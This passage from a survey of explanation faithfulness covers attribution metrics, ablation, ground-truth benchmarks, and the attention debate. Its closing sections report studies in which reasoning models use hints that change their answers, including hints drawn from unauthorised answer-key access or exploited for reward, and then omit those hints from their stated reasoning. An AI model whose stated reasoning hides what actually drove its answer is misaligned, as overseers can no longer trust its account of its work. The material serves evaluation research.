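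Yeh and colleagues prove a general version of this. For tiny changes to single features, the explanation with the lowest infidelity approaches the gradient. For a particular way of randomly choosing features to remove, it equals the Shapley values. If the only change is from the input to a fixed baseline, any attribution that satisfies completeness has an infidelity of zero. Many common methods are therefore optimal for some choice of changes, so the researcher's choice partly determines which method scores best.

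Their other measure concerns stability. Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation when the input moves by at most a distance $r$:

$$\text{max-sensitivity} = \max_{\lVert y - x \rVert \le r} \lVert \phi(y) - \phi(x) \rVert$$

Yeh and colleagues note that an explanation that never changes gets a perfect score of zero, so they use the measure only together with infidelity. In their main comparison, they removed square patches from the input and multiplied the gradient-based maps by the input. They calculated the "Square" explanation to minimize infidelity for these removals.

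| Method | MNIST: infidelity | MNIST: max-sensitivity | ImageNet: infidelity | ImageNet: max-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.38 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 1.16 |
| Gradient with SmoothGrad | 1.89 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.88 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 1.72 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 2.38 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 1.09 |
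| Square | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 1.33 |

SmoothGrad made explanations more stable and usually slightly more accurate, and never less accurate. Square necessarily had the lowest infidelity, but on ImageNet it was also the least stable. Guided Backpropagation did better than Integrated Gradients on ImageNet, even though randomising the network barely changes its maps. Low infidelity compared with other methods is therefore weak evidence that an explanation reflects what the network learned.

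### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, an explanation is often a rationale, a few words or sentences selected as the reason for an output. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembles seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support the right answer. The texts range from sentence pairs of about 16 words or word pieces to medical articles of nearly 5,000. *ERASER* scores a rationale's plausibility (its agreement with the human markings) separately from its faithfulness.

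They measure faithfulness in two ways. If $m(x)$ is the model's probability for its predicted class, $r$ is the rationale and $x \setminus r$ is the text without it, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

High comprehensiveness means that removing the rationale lowers the model's confidence. Low sufficiency is better because it means that the rationale alone gives nearly the same probability as the whole text.

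Suppose a model gives the film review above a probability of 0.95 of being positive, and the rationale is the word "great". If the probability is 0.92 for that word alone, sufficiency is 0.03, which is good. If the probability is still 0.90 without the word, comprehensiveness is only 0.05, which is poor. The word "great" was therefore enough for the prediction but not necessary for it. This difference can't be seen from a single removal score, so using both is more useful when a text contains redundant evidence.

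However, both measures use the original model's output on altered text, without retraining the model. A single word, or an article with its key sentences missing, may be unlike anything in the training data. A model might lose confidence because the text is unfamiliar, which would raise comprehensiveness and make sufficiency look worse. DeYoung and colleagues call the best way to measure faithfulness an open question and present their measures as a starting point. They also found that no existing model handled all seven datasets well, since the texts and rationales differ so much in length. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that the two measures can rank two rationales in opposite orders.

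### Removing parts of the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability now apply the same idea inside networks. They switch off, or ablate, a neuron or another component and measure how the output changes. In their 2025 work on sparse language models, Gao and colleagues used internal counterparts of both ERASER measures. They tested sufficiency by freezing each component outside a circuit at its average value, and comprehensiveness by deleting only the circuit.

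Several of the objections to removing pixels apply here too. An average value can be as unnatural inside a network as a grey patch is in a photograph. In Gao and colleagues' circuit for quotation marks, one neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. If both kinds are equally common, its average could be close to zero, a value it might never take after a real quotation mark. Later layers would then receive a signal that did not occur in training, which could cause part of any fall in performance.

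Redundancy can also make removal tests misleading. Suppose two neurons both detect an opening quotation mark, and a later neuron responds if either is active. Switching off just one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests neurons one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Deleting a whole circuit can reveal such backups. In Gao and colleagues' models, deleting the circuit severely damaged performance, so any backups elsewhere could not fully replace it.

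Retraining would not help here, because the network could learn a new circuit for the same task, and the researcher would no longer be studying the original one. Ablation without retraining avoids ROAR's problem of testing a different model, but it still has the deletion test's problem of unfamiliar inputs.

Another difficulty arises when researchers use the same measure to find an explanation and to judge it. Cai and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Wang and Wang, who searched directly for the removal order that changes a prediction most and found sequences that no longer explained the model. A search for the smallest circuit that survives ablation could fail similarly, by finding components that do the task only when everything else is frozen. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that their models would make mistakes on long lists, and this result is valuable partly because it does not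 depend on ablation.

Song and colleagues also warn about the use of attribution methods in the search for circuits. If researchers choose a method only for its good ROAR score, its bias towards smooth maps could affect the circuits they find. Song and colleagues have not yet shown this effect, since their experiments all used images. They expect that the bias might take a different form in text, where importance need not vary as smoothly between neighbouring words as between neighbouring pixels.

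## Tests with a known right answer

A removal test judges an explanation by how the model reacts to altered inputs, so a bad score may come from the alteration rather than the explanation. Some researchers instead construct the data, and sometimes the model too, so that they know in advance which features the model uses. They then check whether an explanation identifies those features.

The simplest right answer to test against is a box that a person has drawn around the object in a photograph. In the "pointing game", an explanation method scores a hit if the pixel it ranks highest lies inside the box. However, Covert and Lee (2022) point out in *Evaluating XAI* that a good score on such a test requires both a correct explanation and a model that relies on the expected features.

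*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the label in the data from those that influence the model's prediction. Only the latter matter for faithfulness. In Hooker and colleagues' artificial data, for example, a model could use uninformative features to cancel noise, so those features would influence its prediction without determining the label.

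### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *BIM*, cut objects such as dogs out of one collection of photographs and pasted them at random positions into scenes, such as bamboo forests, from another. Their 100,000 images paired each of ten kinds of object with each of ten kinds of scene. They trained one network on these images to name the object and another to name the scene. The object should matter a great deal to the first network and not at all to the second, because it gives no clue to the scene.

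They checked that the networks behaved this way. The table shows the percentage of test images each network classified correctly. Guessing would give about 10 per cent.

| Image shown | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene together | 91.1 | 94.0 |
| Only the part the network should use | 93.1 | 93.6 |
| Only the part the network should ignore | 9.7 | 9.8 |

They then scored the explanation methods in three ways:

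- **Model contrast** is the average attribution to the object's pixels in the object network minus the average in the scene network. The subtraction prevents a method from doing well by giving every pixel zero.
- **Input dependence** concerns the scene network only. It is the share of images in which the pasted object gets less attribution than the piece of scenery it covers. Random maps score 50 per cent.
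- **Input independence** uses a patch that looks like a dog to a person but that Yang and Kim optimised to leave the network's logits almost unchanged. It is the share of images in which adding the patch changes the attribution to that area by less than 10 per cent.

Grad-CAM had the highest model contrast of the saliency maps. Grad-CAM and the gradient also did best on input dependence, although the gradient had low contrast. In the input independence test, most of the other methods wrongly marked the dog-like patch as important in more than 80 per cent of images. Guided Backpropagation highlighted it especially clearly. Yang and Kim attribute these errors partly to multiplying by the input, as Integrated Gradients and gradient times input do.

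The right answer is less certain in the input independence test than in the other two. A network can use a patch and still give the same output if the patch's evidence for and against a class cancels out, and in that case a faithful map should change.

Yang and Kim also varied how useful the object was for identifying the scene. When they pasted dogs only into bamboo forests, removing the dog lowered a scene network's accuracy on bamboo forests from 97 to 78 per cent. The dog became less useful as they added it to more kinds of scene. Grad-CAM's attributions to the dog closely tracked this decline, while those of the other saliency methods changed much less, and Guided Backpropagation outlined the dog throughout.

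Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, repeated the experiment with 53 kinds of object, 100 kinds of scene and two types of network. They noticed that Grad-CAM gives higher values than other methods everywhere, which inflates its model contrast, so they added a contrast ratio that compares the object's share of the whole map in the object and scene networks. In the table, "wrong credit" is the percentage of images in which the scene network's map gave the object more attribution than the scenery it covered.

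| Method | Wrong credit, ResNet-50 | Wrong credit, VGG-16 | Contrast ratio, ResNet-50 | Contrast ratio, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.310 | 0.666 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 20.1 | 2.7 | 0.301 | 0.630 |
| Integrated Gradients | 11.2 | 12.4 | 0.285 | 0.633 |
| Grad-CAM | 9.0 | 19.6 | 0.205 | 0.693 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation | 20.3 | 28.3 | 0.653 | 0.774 |

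Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation, which subtracts the evidence against a class from the evidence for it, came first on one score and last on the other. Even when the right answer is known, then, the ranking of methods can depend on the score. Grad-CAM's contrast ratio was the lowest on ResNet-50 and the second highest on VGG-16. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to resolution, since Grad-CAM's grid had 7 by 7 cells on ResNet-50 and 14 by 14 on VGG-16.

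They also saw rankings change with the settings used for the same type of network, and they doubt that a ranking from this benchmark holds for other data. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) similarly found that results on one dataset do not necessarily hold for another.

### Planted faults

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked which faults an explanation can reveal. They introduced four faults and tested 15 attribution methods, mostly on a network that distinguishes birds from dogs.

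To create the first fault, Adebayo and colleagues placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network then classified 97 per cent of empty backgrounds as the matching animal, so it had learned to use the backgrounds. They compared each method's maps with an ideal map that gives all the attribution to the background. The maps from thirteen methods had a structural similarity to the ideal map of between 0.44 and 0.70, compared with almost zero for random noise. Those from Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad scored only 0.06 and 0.08.

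Adebayo and colleagues also tried a second ideal map, which weights the background by each method's own attributions for the same background without an animal. All 15 methods scored at least 0.78, and VarGrad scored highest, at 0.98. They conclude that the methods can reveal this fault. The first comparison supports that conclusion for most methods, but the second is partly circular, because a method that made the same mistake with and without the animal would score well. Accuracy on empty backgrounds shows only that the background was enough for a prediction. The network may also have used the animals when they were present, in which case the ideal maps are not quite right.

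The second fault was a wrong label on 10 per cent of the training images. For a mislabelled image, the maps closely resembled those from a network trained with the correct label, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99. A person looking at the maps would probably not notice the error. The maps may still be faithful, since a network that has learned to label a particular dog a bird may well do so using the part of the image that shows the dog. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that methods that trace a prediction back to influential training examples may work better for this fault.

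The third fault, resetting a network's upper layers, repeats the randomisation test. Guided Backpropagation, Deconvnet and several related methods again failed to reveal it.

To test the fourth fault, Adebayo and colleagues gave pictures of clothes to networks trained on other kinds of image. The gradient maps from a network trained on digits had a structural similarity of 0.70 to those from a network trained on clothes, but the rank correlation was 0.001. The maps looked alike even though their pixel rankings were unrelated, so visual inspection could easily miss this fault. The researchers also showed maps to 54 people, who judged the models mainly by their predicted labels.

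### Networks with weights set by hand

We can never be completely sure which features a trained network uses. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in their tests on tabular data by choosing the weights themselves. Each small network performs one known operation, much as a unit test in software checks one function. The table shows some of the operations, with the researchers' illustrations.

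| Operation | Illustration | What the attribution should show |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | A fever drug makes a normal temperature less reassuring | One feature cancels the effect of another |
| Meaningful zero | A heart rate of 0 indicates that the heart has stopped | The zero matters |
| Interaction | Salary affects a credit score differently for young and old clients | Salary gets the weight for that age group |
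| Irrelevance | A feature adds the same amount to the logit of every class | The feature has no effect on the predicted probabilities |

Even when the model's calculation is known, the right attribution can depend on the baseline and on which output is being explained. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients must give a heart rate of 0 an attribution of zero because the input equals the baseline, which is correct for that baseline but useless to a doctor. In the irrelevance test, if a feature raises two logits from 2 and 1 to 5 and 4, the probabilities stay the same. An explanation of the probability should therefore give the feature an attribution of zero, but an explanation of the first logit should give it 3. A bad test score may therefore mean that the user chose the wrong baseline or the wrong output to explain.

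These tests can also expose programming errors. Lee and colleagues used them to find a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements feature attribution.

*ShapBPT* (2026) goes further and replaces the network with a formula, on the grounds that a trained network may recognise an object from part of it or use weak correlations. If $G$ is the set of pixels in the object and $S$ the set of visible pixels, the score is

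$$v(S) = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|}$$

Only the object's pixels contribute, and they contribute equally, so exact Shapley values would reproduce the outline of the object. The test therefore measures how well a method approximates those values with limited computation. It provides little evidence of how the method would handle a deep network, and it cannot include Grad-CAM, which needs a network's internal layers.

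Other work keeps the trained network but makes the data easier to interpret. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The backgrounds do not predict the shape, so any attribution to them counts as an error. Some of the shapes are very small, which makes the test hard for coarse maps such as Grad-CAM's. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) introduces a benchmark of tabular datasets with known attributions, and a method that gave the least attribution to noise features on every one of them. The same researchers designed both, so this result needs confirmation on other people's tests.

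### Planted words

For text, Sarpong and Commey recommend a procedure devised by Bastings and colleagues. Researchers plant a word in the training texts that gives away the label, confirm that the trained model uses it, and check whether an attribution method ranks it near the top. Without the confirmation, a low rank could mean that the model learned to ignore the word.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies a similar idea to sparse autoencoder features in a language model. It uses 100 pairs of texts that differ by a small edit and tests whether SHAP ranks the features affected by the edit above randomly chosen ones. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that an affected feature ranks above an unaffected one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. SHAP's AUC was 0.79 when the edit inserted text and 0.52 when it removed text.

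The answer key was imperfect, because the signal that SHAP had to explain moved in the expected direction for only 77 per cent of removals and 70 per cent of insertions. This imperfection cannot explain why SHAP did worse on removals, since the key was slightly more reliable for them.

### The horse classifier and the source tag

Researchers have also used explanations to find flaws that nobody planted. The best-known case is in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

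The researchers compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises many small patches of a photograph in one long list of numbers. Both recognised horses very accurately. The deep network's LRP heatmap marked the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's marked the lower left corner, where a tag named the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

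Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the finding by removing and adding the tag. Cutting it out of horse pictures greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's prediction but hardly affected the deep network's. Adding it to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". This evidence would convince even someone who distrusted LRP, because it depends only on the classifier's outputs.

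People had to inspect heatmaps one by one to find the tag, which is too slow for a large dataset. The researchers therefore partly automated the search:

1. They compute a heatmap for every image of a class.
2. They group similar heatmaps by spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvalues of a matrix built from their similarities. A large gap between successive eigenvalues suggests that the groups are distinct.
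3. A person looks at each group and judges whether the strategy makes sense.

For the Fisher vector classifier, this produced four groups of horse pictures. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on the tag in the remaining two, one of upright photographs and one of wide photographs.

The clustering also revealed a flaw in the deep network. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the edges. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as evidence for "aeroplane". Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

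### The X-ray classifier and the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018) trained a deep network on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUC for pneumonia was 0.931 on new images from these two sources, but 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana.

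Pneumonia was present in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2 per cent of the NIH images. Ranking patients by hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.861 on the combined images. The network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images when tested on each set separately, which suggests that part of its combined score came from telling the hospitals apart.

A second network, trained to name the hospital, was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the images from both sources. This shows that the information was available, as a successful probe would, but not that the pneumonia network used it. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues built training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia but different rates at the two hospitals. When the disease was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network did better on new images from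 those hospitals than when the rates were equal. The improvement did not carry over to images from Indiana. This is good evidence that the network had learned to use the difference between hospitals.

Saliency maps played a smaller part here than in the horse case. Zech and colleagues made maps for the network that identified the hospital, and some highlighted the markers that show the left or right side of the body. Many other regions of the images could also be used to identify the hospital. Rudin says the pneumonia network picked up on the word "portable" in an image, which indicates the type of X-ray machine. Hospitals often use portable machines for patients too ill to leave the ward, so the network could use the word to predict disease without detecting signs of disease in the image. Zech and colleagues say they cannot fully assess which other factors contributed to the differences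 between hospitals.

### Flaws that explanations miss

When a benchmark has planted cues, researchers can count how often a method misses one. No such count exists for real models, because flaws that nobody finds are not published. The horse tag and the X-rays therefore show that explanations can help find flaws, but not how often they do.

The horse tag was also easy to spot in a heatmap because it occupied a small corner away from the horse. A heatmap would be less likely to reveal that a model relied on the wrong property of the horse itself, such as its colour. Even when a clue is visible, someone without the right knowledge may not recognise the problem, as with the rule that treated asthma as protective.

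*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that current evaluations might not transfer to real cases, and proposes a shared collection of misleading datasets and faulty models. The aeroplane padding shows why it matters to count misses. Lapuschkin and colleagues did not notice it when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand, and found it only through clustering.

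## Attention weights and written reasons as explanations

Some text models produce something resembling an explanation while computing their output, without a separate post hoc method. Many classifiers from around 2019 assigned an attention weight to each word, and today's language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. Both are easy to obtain and read, but they can mislead readers about what determined the output.

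### A weighted average over words

In a typical text classifier with attention, an encoder reads the text and produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word. A small trained component gives the state $h_t$ of word $t$ a score $e_t$. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights $\alpha_t$, which are positive and add up to 1, and the model uses them to average the states:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp e_t}{\sum_k \exp e_k}, \qquad \bar{h} = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

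The final layer receives only the average $\bar{h}$, so a word with a weight near zero seems unable to affect the prediction, and a word with a weight of 0.6 seems to account for most of it. Researchers often drew the weights as a heatmap over the text and presented the brightest words as the reasons for the output.

This reading overlooks two things. If the final layer computes a logit by multiplying $\bar{h}$ by a fixed list of weights $\theta$, then

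$$\theta \cdot \bar{h} = \sum_t \alpha_t s_t, \qquad s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

Each word contributes its attention weight times $s_t$, but the heatmap shows only the attention weight. A word with a large weight contributes nothing if its $s_t$ is zero. A word's hidden state can also contain information about other words. Many encoders were recurrent networks that read the text in both directions, so the state for "was" could record that "waste" occurs elsewhere in the review.

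### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights are faithful explanations. They trained models on film reviews, tweets, news articles and hospital records, and on question-answering and sentence-comparison tasks. They reasoned that faithful weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction.

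For the comparison, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when they left the word out. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The table gives average values for a recurrent encoder and a simple "averaging" encoder that processes each word separately. The first four tasks have two classes, and their values are for the class coded 0.

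| Task | Attention and gradient, recurrent | Attention and gradient, averaging | Attention and leaving words out, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| AG News, world or business | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| 20 Newsgroups, baseball or hockey | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Diabetes, from hospital records | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

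On IMDB, a rank correlation of 0.37 means that attention and the gradient ranked about 68 per cent of word pairs in the same order. With the averaging encoder, they agreed on more than 80 per cent of pairs.

Long texts contain many unimportant words whose ranking is arbitrary, which lowers $\tau$. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but point out that the gradient and leaving words out agreed with each other much better on the same texts. Their gradient holds the attention weights fixed, so it misses any effect a word has by changing those weights. Leaving a word out captures that effect and gave similar results. Because $\tau$ covers the whole text, attention may still agree with the other measures about the few most important words.

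### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights of trained models and kept everything else the same. They shuffled the weights of each text 100 times and found many texts whose prediction hardly changed, including some where a single word had originally received a large weight. They also searched for weights $\tilde{\alpha}$ as different as possible from the original ones:

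$$\max_{\tilde{\alpha}} \; \text{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |f(\tilde{\alpha}) - f(\alpha)| \le 0.01$$

Here $f$ is the predicted probability. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that fall on entirely different words. For many texts, the search found weights with a JSD close to this maximum. In one negative film review, the original heatmap emphasised "waste" and the new one emphasised "was", but the predicted probability that the review was positive stayed at 0.01. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, probably because a few words in them reveal the diagnosis.

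The formula for the logit helps explain these results. Suppose a negative review has three words, and a recurrent encoder has spread the negative sentiment over all three states, so that $s_t$ is −2.0, −2.1 and −1.9. Any set of attention weights then gives a logit between −2.1 and −1.9. If the encoder instead treats each word separately and the values are 0, 0 and −6, the attention weights can give any logit from −6 to 0.

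Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but dispute the conclusions from the altered weights. The component that computes the weights was trained together with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace bypassed it and chose new weights separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that this does not show that any trained model would produce such weights. They also object that attention can provide *an* explanation without providing the only one. Many different weightings will inevitably give the same result, because the model combines the words of an IMDB review, 179 on average, into one number.

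Jain and Wallace concede that the attention component might never produce the weights they constructed, and that a prediction may have several plausible explanations. They think a model should highlight all of the plausible explanations when there are several.

To see whether a real model could behave this way, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversary. This was a complete network $a$ that learned to imitate the predictions of an ordinary network $b$ while using different attention weights on the same texts:

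$$\text{loss} = |f_a(x) - f_b(x)| - \lambda \, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

KL is another measure of how much two sets of attention weights differ, and a larger $\lambda$ pushes them further apart. The adversary had to use one set of parameters for the whole dataset, so it was much more constrained than a separate search for each text.

Such adversaries exist. On IMDB, one had attention weights with an average JSD of 0.405 from the originals, yet its predicted probabilities differed by only 0.014 on average. Larger differences in the weights reduced performance more. On Diabetes, the adversary's F1 score fell from 0.775 at a JSD of 0.409 to 0.645 at 0.693. (F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases found, and 1 is perfect.) On SST, a set of short film-review extracts, the weights could change almost without limit and with little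 effect on performance. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention is manipulable, but much less than the earlier search suggested.

The adversary shows that a developer could train a model to display misleading weights, but not that the original model's weights are unfaithful, because the adversary is a different model and may reach the same predictions in a different way. The separate searches, which do concern the original model, show that its final layer often gives the same output for very different weights, although the model might never produce those weights itself.

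### What the trained weights contain

Wiegreffe and Pinter ran three more tests. In one, they retrained the network with the same attention weight on every word. In another, they replaced the recurrent encoder with a simple model that sees each word separately, and imposed attention weights from outside. They left the two news datasets out of this test. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB | AG News | 20 Newsgroups |
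|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, trained attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 | 0.964 | 0.942 |
| Recurrent, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 | 0.960 | 0.934 |
| Simple, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 | | |
| Simple, learns its own weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 | | |
| Simple, weights from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 | | |
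| Simple, weights from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 | | |

Training with equal attention weights barely hurt performance on AG News but clearly hurt it on Diabetes. Wiegreffe and Pinter infer that the news datasets cannot settle the dispute, because attention cannot be expected to explain a model that does not need it. They dropped 20 Newsgroups, where performance fell by 0.008, but kept SST, where it fell by 0.009, so the choice between these two was close. The test also shares a weakness with ROAR, since a retrained network may perform well without attention even if the original network relied on it.

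The simple model did best with weights from the recurrent network on three of the four datasets, and nearly best on the fourth, so those weights contain information about which words are useful for the task. But a word can be useful for predicting the label without being the one the recurrent network used, so this is not quite evidence of faithfulness. The pattern of weights might also reveal the label, as the shape of the gaps does in ROAR.

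The score of 0.503 on Diabetes exaggerates the failure of adversarial weights, because those weights came from an adversary with a high $\lambda$ whose own F1 score was only 0.690. The IMDB result is better evidence because the adversary there scored 0.905, no worse than the original network, but the simple model scored only 0.700 with the adversary's weights.

In the remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter measured ordinary variation by training eight models that differed only in their random starting weights. On SST, the models' attention weights were similar. On Diabetes, the weights for patients without the disease already varied a great deal, so an adversary's different weights for those patients are less remarkable. This variation is still a problem for anyone who wants to learn about the disease from a heatmap of the weights, because another training run would have highlighted different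 words.

### Erasing attention weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test of attention, asking only whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states by importance to the prediction, regardless of which words those states contain information about. They set individual weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed.

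One test on recurrent networks that attend to whole sentences compared erasing the largest attention weight with erasing another weight chosen at random. In 8 to 12 per cent of documents, only erasing the largest weight changed the class, and in 1 to 3 per cent only erasing the random weight did, so large weights tend to matter more. But in 84 to 90 per cent of documents neither erasure changed the class, probably in part because several sentences contained enough evidence for it.

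They then erased attention weights from largest to smallest until the class changed, and compared this order with a ranking by the gradient of the output with respect to each weight. In every network with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. For a single logit, this gradient is $s_t$, the quantity the heatmap leaves out. In networks without an encoder, where each state describes one word, the attention ranking did about as well as the gradient ranking or better.

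### From recurrent networks to transformers

Attention weights over a recurrent encoder give a noisy ranking of importance, and they need further tests before anyone presents them as the reasons for a prediction. But they are not arbitrary, and finding other weights that give the same prediction does not prove them meaningless. The title *Attention is not Explanation* is too broad even for the networks of 2019, since attention agreed fairly well with other measures when the encoder was simple. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) describes the question as still open and reports that the weights mattered more in tasks with pairs of texts.

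The transformers behind today's language models apply attention in many layers, rather than in a single step before the output. A transformer with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer calculates 1,024 sets of weights for every position in the text. Jain and Wallace tried the transformer's scoring formula in their own classifiers and got similar results, but did not test a transformer. Serrano and Smith examined only the last attention layer of each network and warned that multiple heads, or attention inside the encoder, might behave differently.

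The 2019 numbers therefore do not apply to transformers, but the main difficulty probably does. After a few layers, the hidden state for a word also contains information about other words, so a large weight on a position does not show which word mattered. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability more often use attention weights to see where one head takes information from, then test that interpretation by intervening on the model, as Gao and colleagues did when they deleted their circuit for quotation marks.

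### Explanations in words

In 2019, some models produced a rationale or a sentence together with the prediction. In 2016, Tao Lei and colleagues designed a model that first selects words from the text and then predicts from those words alone. As Jain and Wallace note, the selected words are responsible for the output by construction. A reader still cannot see how the model uses them or why it selected them.

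A generated sentence has no such link to the prediction. A system trained on explanations written by people learns what a person would say, and it may do this well without any information about what the classifier used. Researchers in this period often asked people to rate the sentences and, according to Wiegreffe and Pinter, found that explanations generated after the prediction increased users' trust. This is evidence that the explanations were plausible, but not that they were faithful to how the classifier made its prediction.

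Language models now often generate their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Because the model takes this text as input when it produces the answer, the text can be one of the answer's causes. But it may leave out other causes, and a reader has no direct way to notice what is missing.

### Planted hints

Researchers can test for such omissions if they know one cause in advance, just as they do when they plant a revealing word in training data. The usual test has three steps:

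1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), with six types of hint and questions from two standard sets, MMLU (general academic knowledge) and GPQA (graduate-level science). According to the summary in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers increased how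 often the reasoning mentioned hints, but only modestly before the rate levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning disclosed this less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions from the same two sets. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Five of the six hint types changed 10,276 answers. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The sixth type, which moved the target answer to the top of the list, changed too few answers to analyse.

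| Hint | What the model is told | Answers changed | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | A tag next to the question lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
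| Unethical | This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Overall, the models acknowledged 69.7 per cent of hints, with rates ranging from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size did not predict the rate. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 per cent of hints, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests three possible reasons for the difference: his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since 2025, and the judges applied different standards.

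Final answers disclosed much less than the reasoning did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer in 55.4 per cent of 10,506 cases, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. A final answer is a short summary that leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, though Young describes the omission as models suppressing what they recognise. Either way, people who see only the answer will miss most of the disclosures.

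### The judge and the type of hint

The percentages depend heavily on the method used to judge what counts as an acknowledgement. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways. The share classified as faithful was 74.4 per cent with a search for set phrases, 82.6 per cent with the same search followed by a panel of three language models, and 69.7 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. For the professor's opinion, the share was 97.3 per cent with the panel method and 53.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

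This difference arises because a model's reasoning can mention a hint without relying on it. A model might note the professor's opinion, work through the question and arrive at the professor's answer. The phrase search counts the mention, whereas a stricter judge checks whether the model would have reached the same answer without the hint. The choice of method also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first of 12 with the panel and seventh with Claude Sonnet 4.

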